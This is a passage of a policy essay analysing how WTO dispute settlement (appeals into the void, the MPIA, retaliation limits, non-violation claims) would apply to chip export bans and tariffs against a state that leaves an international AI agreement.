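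In 1974, Germany restricted landings of Icelandic fish during a dispute over fishing rights. It told the GATT Council that a ban justified as a countermeasure under general international law could not be illegal under GATT. Iceland answered that GATT was concerned only with its own rules. The members did not settle the point, and governments have seldom made Germany's argument since. Saudi Arabia and its allies defended their measures against Qatar as countermeasures in an aviation case before the International Court of Justice, but there is no sign that Saudi Arabia used this defence before the WTO panel.

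The argument against allowing countermeasures as a defence in WTO disputes is mostly about who would judge the original breach. In *Mexico – Soft Drinks*, the Appellate Body did not want panels to decide whether a state had broken a treaty outside the WTO. Its ruling concerned Article XX(d), so it did not formally decide whether customary law offers a separate defence, but a panel would probably reject one for the same reason. Members could reduce this problem by relying on another body's finding of breach. Under the draft treaty, that finding would come from the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, which might well be the states defending the chip ban. A ruling from an independent court would carry far more weight, but the draft would need a clause giving a court the power to make it.

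## What happens after a state wins or loses at the WTO

If none of these defences worked, the leaving state would win its case, but winning would not guarantee it any chips. A WTO dispute takes years, the losing government can often block the ruling, and the strongest remedy is permission for the winner to restrict trade in return.

### From complaint to retaliation

The leaving state would begin by requesting consultations with each government it accused. If talks did not settle the dispute within 60 days, it could ask the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), on which all WTO members sit, to set up a panel. The defending government could block the first request. If the leaving state asked again at a later meeting, the DSB would set up the panel unless every member present, including the leaving state, objected.

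Brazil has reached this stage in a dispute that closely resembles one over the punitive tariff. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) describes an extra American duty of 25% on all Brazilian products, with some exemptions, and another of 12.5% linked to allegations of forced labour. Consultations in September 2026 failed, and the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on 24 November, but it cannot block a second one.

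The table compares the official timetable with the European Union's complaint about American duties on Spanish olives.

| Stage | Time the rules allow | The olives dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days | Requested January 2019 |
| Panel | 6 to 9 months once the panelists are in place | Report in November 2021 |
| Appeal | 60 to 90 days | None |
| Time to comply | Normally no more than 15 months | Ended January 2023 |
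| Ruling on whether the loser has complied | 90 days | February 2024 |
| Arbitration over the amount, then authorisation to retaliate | 60 days from the compliance deadline | Authorisation in late 2025 |

SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* records the authorisation, which came almost seven years after the complaint, even though the United States had not appealed. The panel stage alone can take most of that time. China waited more than four and a half years for its panel report on the American steel duties, though two panels that reported on Chinese complaints in 2026 took only about 22 months from the request for consultations. The parties can also agree to a delay. In one of those 2026 cases, China and Türkiye have asked the DSB to postpone considering the report until 17 December 2026 while they negotiate.

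AI advances much faster than WTO disputes do. Two weeks after the European Union filed its olives complaint, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a plausible short news story. A few months before the European Union could retaliate, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Even a 22-month case would last as long as five of the four-month data centre projects Finke has in mind.

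The delay mostly helps the members of the AI agreement. A panel cannot order them to resume sales while it hears the case, and the chips in dispute may be a generation or two out of date by the time it reports. If the members wanted only to halt dangerous training temporarily, an unlawful chip export ban might achieve that before the panel ruled on it.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

The Appellate Body should have seven judges, three of whom hear each appeal. WTO members appoint them by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The United States began blocking replacements in 2017. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal, and the last judge's term ended in November 2020.

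On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies. According to the WTO, the United States refused again. It argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments never negotiated, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Colombia replied that members have a duty to fill vacancies as they arise, whatever reforms they are discussing.

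A losing government can appeal without anyone's permission. The appeal holds up adoption of the panel report, and with no judges in office to hear it, it stays pending indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". Without an adopted report, the winner cannot ask for authorisation to retaliate.

By April 2025, governments had appealed 32 panel rulings to the non-functional Appellate Body, according to *Appellate Body*, an online encyclopedia article that cites WTO figures. The European Union appealed another in November 2025, in a dispute with Indonesia over steel. Its reply defending the appeal is in EEAS's *EU statements at the Dispute Settlement Body meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026). The United States brought the total to at least 34 by appealing the January 2026 ruling on its clean energy subsidies. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*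 (Kanth, 2026) points out that the United States is still blocking the appointment of the judges who would hear the case.

The security disputes produced six such appeals: one against the Saudi report, four against the steel reports and one against the report on Hong Kong labels. Indonesia used the same method to keep its ban on exporting nickel ore. A panel found in November 2022 that the ban broke Article XI, and Indonesia appealed the next month.

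WTO members are discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would close this route. They held an information session on the idea in October 2026, but according to Trade β Blog, there has been no reported movement in the dispute settlement talks since December 2024.

### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020, some members created a substitute by promising to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, which the WTO's dispute rules allow when both governments agree. Under this Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), each appeal is heard by three arbitrators drawn at random from a standing pool of ten. Their award binds both sides without a vote by the DSB.

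The MPIA reached 62 members with 60.4% of world trade when Cambodia joined in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and Malaysia among the participants, but not the United States, South Korea, Taiwan or India. Of the five exporters on which Belfield's chip agreement depends, only Japan and the Netherlands (through the European Union) therefore participate. China and the United States would lead the coalition in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but only China is an MPIA member.

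The MPIA applies only when both sides belong to it. Otherwise, the loser can still appeal into the void, as *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains. A leaving state that belongs to the MPIA would do best to sue Japan and the European Union. The case against the European Union might matter most, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A binding ruling against the Dutch export ban would put pressure on a part of the supply chain that the coalition could not replace.

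A state that has left the AI agreement and is not in the MPIA could join the MPIA even after filing its complaint, as long as the panel had not yet sent the parties its draft report. Chip exporters that are in the MPIA, such as Japan, could quit it before adopting the ban, because a participant that quits stays bound only in disputes already under way. Quitting would be lawful, but every other government would take it as a sign that Japan expected to lose.

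Governments that do not both belong to the MPIA can still agree to arbitration for a single dispute. The European Union and Türkiye did so in March 2022 in a dispute over pharmaceuticals, after the panel had given both sides its report in confidence. Türkiye lost the arbitration later that year. A government that knows the panel has ruled against it may therefore still accept arbitration, but it does not have to.

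The first award under the MPIA came in December 2022, in the European Union's complaint about Colombian duties on frozen fries. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, uses it to explain how the process works. Colombia acted on the award but was still removing the last unlawful elements of its procedures in November 2025, almost three years later. A state that won a binding ruling against restrictions on chip exports could wait as long to receive any chips.

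### What a winner may take

Suppose the leaving state gets an adopted report against the punitive tariff and the members keep the tariff anyway. The state sold them $10 billion of goods a year before the tariff and now sells them $6 billion. Its retaliation may not exceed the harm, so it gains the right to put up barriers that block up to about $4 billion a year of the members' exports. No one pays it that money.

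The real calculation would be more contentious, because the arbitrator has to estimate what the leaving state would have sold without the tariff. If its exports would have grown to $11 billion, the ceiling rises to $5 billion. If a recession caused $1 billion of the fall, the ceiling drops to $3 billion. Losses before the compliance deadline do not count. If that deadline came four years after the tariff, the leaving state would have lost $16 billion of sales with no redress. A government that expects to lose can therefore break the rules for several years and owe nothing, provided it withdraws the measure by the deadline.

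Each member also answers only for its own tariff. If a member accounted for 5% of the lost sales, the leaving state could retaliate against it by up to $200 million a year. The state would need a separate complaint against each member, so it would have to choose a few defendants or litigate against the whole coalition.

The chip export ban harms the leaving state by stopping it from buying chips. Arbitrators have mostly measured exports that a complainant could not sell, and they have generally refused to count indirect losses. They might cap retaliation at the value of the chips the state could not buy, perhaps $2 billion a year, even if going without them cost its economy many times more.

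Retaliation is a poor remedy for a small state even when the WTO allows a large amount of it. If the state puts a tariff on goods from the agreement's members, its own consumers and factories pay higher prices, while exporters in a large economy may barely notice the lost sales. Antigua and Barbuda won the *US – Gambling* dispute and asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. In 2007 an arbitrator allowed $21 million a year. Because blocking American goods and services would have hurt Antigua more than the United States, the arbitrator let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead. Antigua threatened to sell American films and software without paying royalties, but never did.

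Intellectual property would be the most promising target for a leaving state too, since the members' technology companies depend on patents and copyright. To suspend protection for it, the state would have to show that retaliating in goods was impractical or ineffective and that the circumstances were serious enough. It would also need the means to use the intellectual property, such as a factory that could make AI chips if it stopped protecting the patents on them.

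### Retaliating without permission

A state blocked by an appeal into the void might retaliate anyway. China and Türkiye did something similar in 2018, when they imposed duties in response to the American steel and aluminium duties without waiting for a ruling. China put an extra duty of 15% or 25% on about $3 billion of American goods.

China and Türkiye both argued that the American duties were really safeguards, and both lost, China in August 2023 and Türkiye four months later. The panels found that the two countries' retaliatory duties broke Articles I and II of the GATT. Panels had ruled against the American duties a year earlier, but this was no defence, because WTO rules do not let a member retaliate against a breach without the WTO's authorisation. Both governments then appealed to the Appellate Body, which no longer has the members to hear cases.

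A leaving state that responded to the chip export ban by cutting off mineral exports would run the same risk. Even if it had a good case against the ban, the members could have an equally good case against it. If they won, it could also block the ruling by appealing, provided that either it or the member it faced was outside the MPIA. The outcome would then depend on which side could bear the lost trade for longer.

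Since 2021, EU law has allowed the European Union to retaliate after winning before a panel if the other side appeals to the defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. Brazil adopted a similar law in 2022. In July 2023, the European Union asked businesses about using this power against Indonesia over its ban on nickel ore exports. These laws require a panel ruling first, which China and Türkiye did not have, but no panel has decided whether the laws comply with the ban on unilateral enforcement. A large state that leaves an AI agreement could pass a similar law.

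### Claims for lost benefits without a breach

GATT also offers a remedy against lawful measures. Under Article XXIII:1(b), a member can complain that another member's measure has taken away a benefit it was entitled to expect, "whether or not it conflicts" with the agreement. In the usual case, a government promises a low tariff on a product in exchange for concessions from the exporting country, then introduces a subsidy that breaks no rule but gives domestic producers the sales that foreign exporters expected to gain.

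The complainant must identify the benefit and show that the measure upset it and that the complainant could not reasonably have foreseen the measure when it negotiated. If the complainant succeeds, the other government may keep the measure but should offer a satisfactory adjustment, such as lower duties on other goods. Such claims rarely succeed. In the best-known WTO case, the United States complained that Japanese policies kept Kodak's film out of Japanese shops, and lost in 1998.

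The United States regards these claims as the proper remedy for security measures because a panel can hear one without deciding whether the measure was justified. The United States could keep its measure and still maintain that only it can judge its own security, while the state that lost trade could seek compensation. The American delegate promised redress in 1947, which fits this view, and the Biden administration's 2024 proposal on the security exception relied on it.

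This is a reasonable compromise in principle. A government that truly needs a measure for its security can accept having to give some compensation for it, and that requirement would discourage false claims. The leaving state would have a reasonable argument against the punitive tariff, since nobody negotiating tariffs in the early 1990s could have foreseen a penalty for leaving an AI treaty. Its argument against the chip export ban would be weaker, because the bargains that panels have protected concern access to another country's market, and protecting a right to buy that country's products would be new.

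The losing party can block a panel's ruling on such a claim, like any other, by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The United States would therefore be directing the leaving state to a remedy that the United States could itself block. Compensation also works badly when a government cuts off all trade. The 1986 panel on the American embargo against Nicaragua noted that authorising Nicaragua to suspend its own obligations would achieve nothing, because no trade was left to restrict.

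### Whether large states still have to care

Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, uses the clean energy ruling to argue that members who demand stricter rules on other countries' subsidies can run prohibited measures of their own "without meaningful consequence". China's complaint about the American chip controls supports this view, since it still has no ruling after almost four years. The prospect of a blocked report may also deter governments from complaining at all. Members filed fewer disputes in 2022 than in any earlier year, and Bown and Mavroidis (2024), in *Things Have Changed*, think appeals into the void must have played a part.

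Filings have since recovered somewhat, to 10 in 2024 and 13 in 2025 (MLex, *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*, 2026). Six of the 2025 complaints concerned the Trump administration's tariffs (IELP Blog, *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019*, 2026). The complainants knew that the United States could block any ruling, so they presumably wanted something else, such as a bargaining position or a public finding that the tariffs were illegal. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) counts 327 disputes against the United States, the European Union, China and Russia between 1995 and September 2025, and concludes that great powers use litigation strategically as well as to enforce rules. It also notes that large traders make more credible threats of retaliation than small ones, so a small state that left an AI agreement would gain less from the same tactic.

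The number of complaints is evidence that governments still find the system useful, but how they design and revise their measures is better evidence of whether losing changes what they do. Colombia changed its duties on fries, and the European Union amended its palm oil rules after losing to Indonesia. When Indonesia asked in 2026 for permission to retaliate, the EU objected that it had already complied, according to EEAS's *EU statements as delivered at the regular DSB meeting* (2026). IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* found that panels still follow the Appellate Body's past rulings, so government lawyers can still predict what a panel would object to. Their advice can shape a trade clause before anyone files a complaint.

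The sceptics are largely right about the United States acting alone. But a chip export ban needs other governments, and several of them are more exposed to WTO rulings. The European Union and Japan have promised to accept binding appeals, and the European Union has spent years criticising governments that avoid them. If American officials asked the Dutch government to stop ASML's sales to a state that had left the agreement but still admitted inspectors, the Dutch could expect to lose a WTO case they could not block. They might still agree, and accept years of authorised retaliation, if they thought the danger serious enough. They would more readily agree to a ban on states that refused inspection, and the leaving state would find it harder to win other governments' support for retaliating against such a ban.
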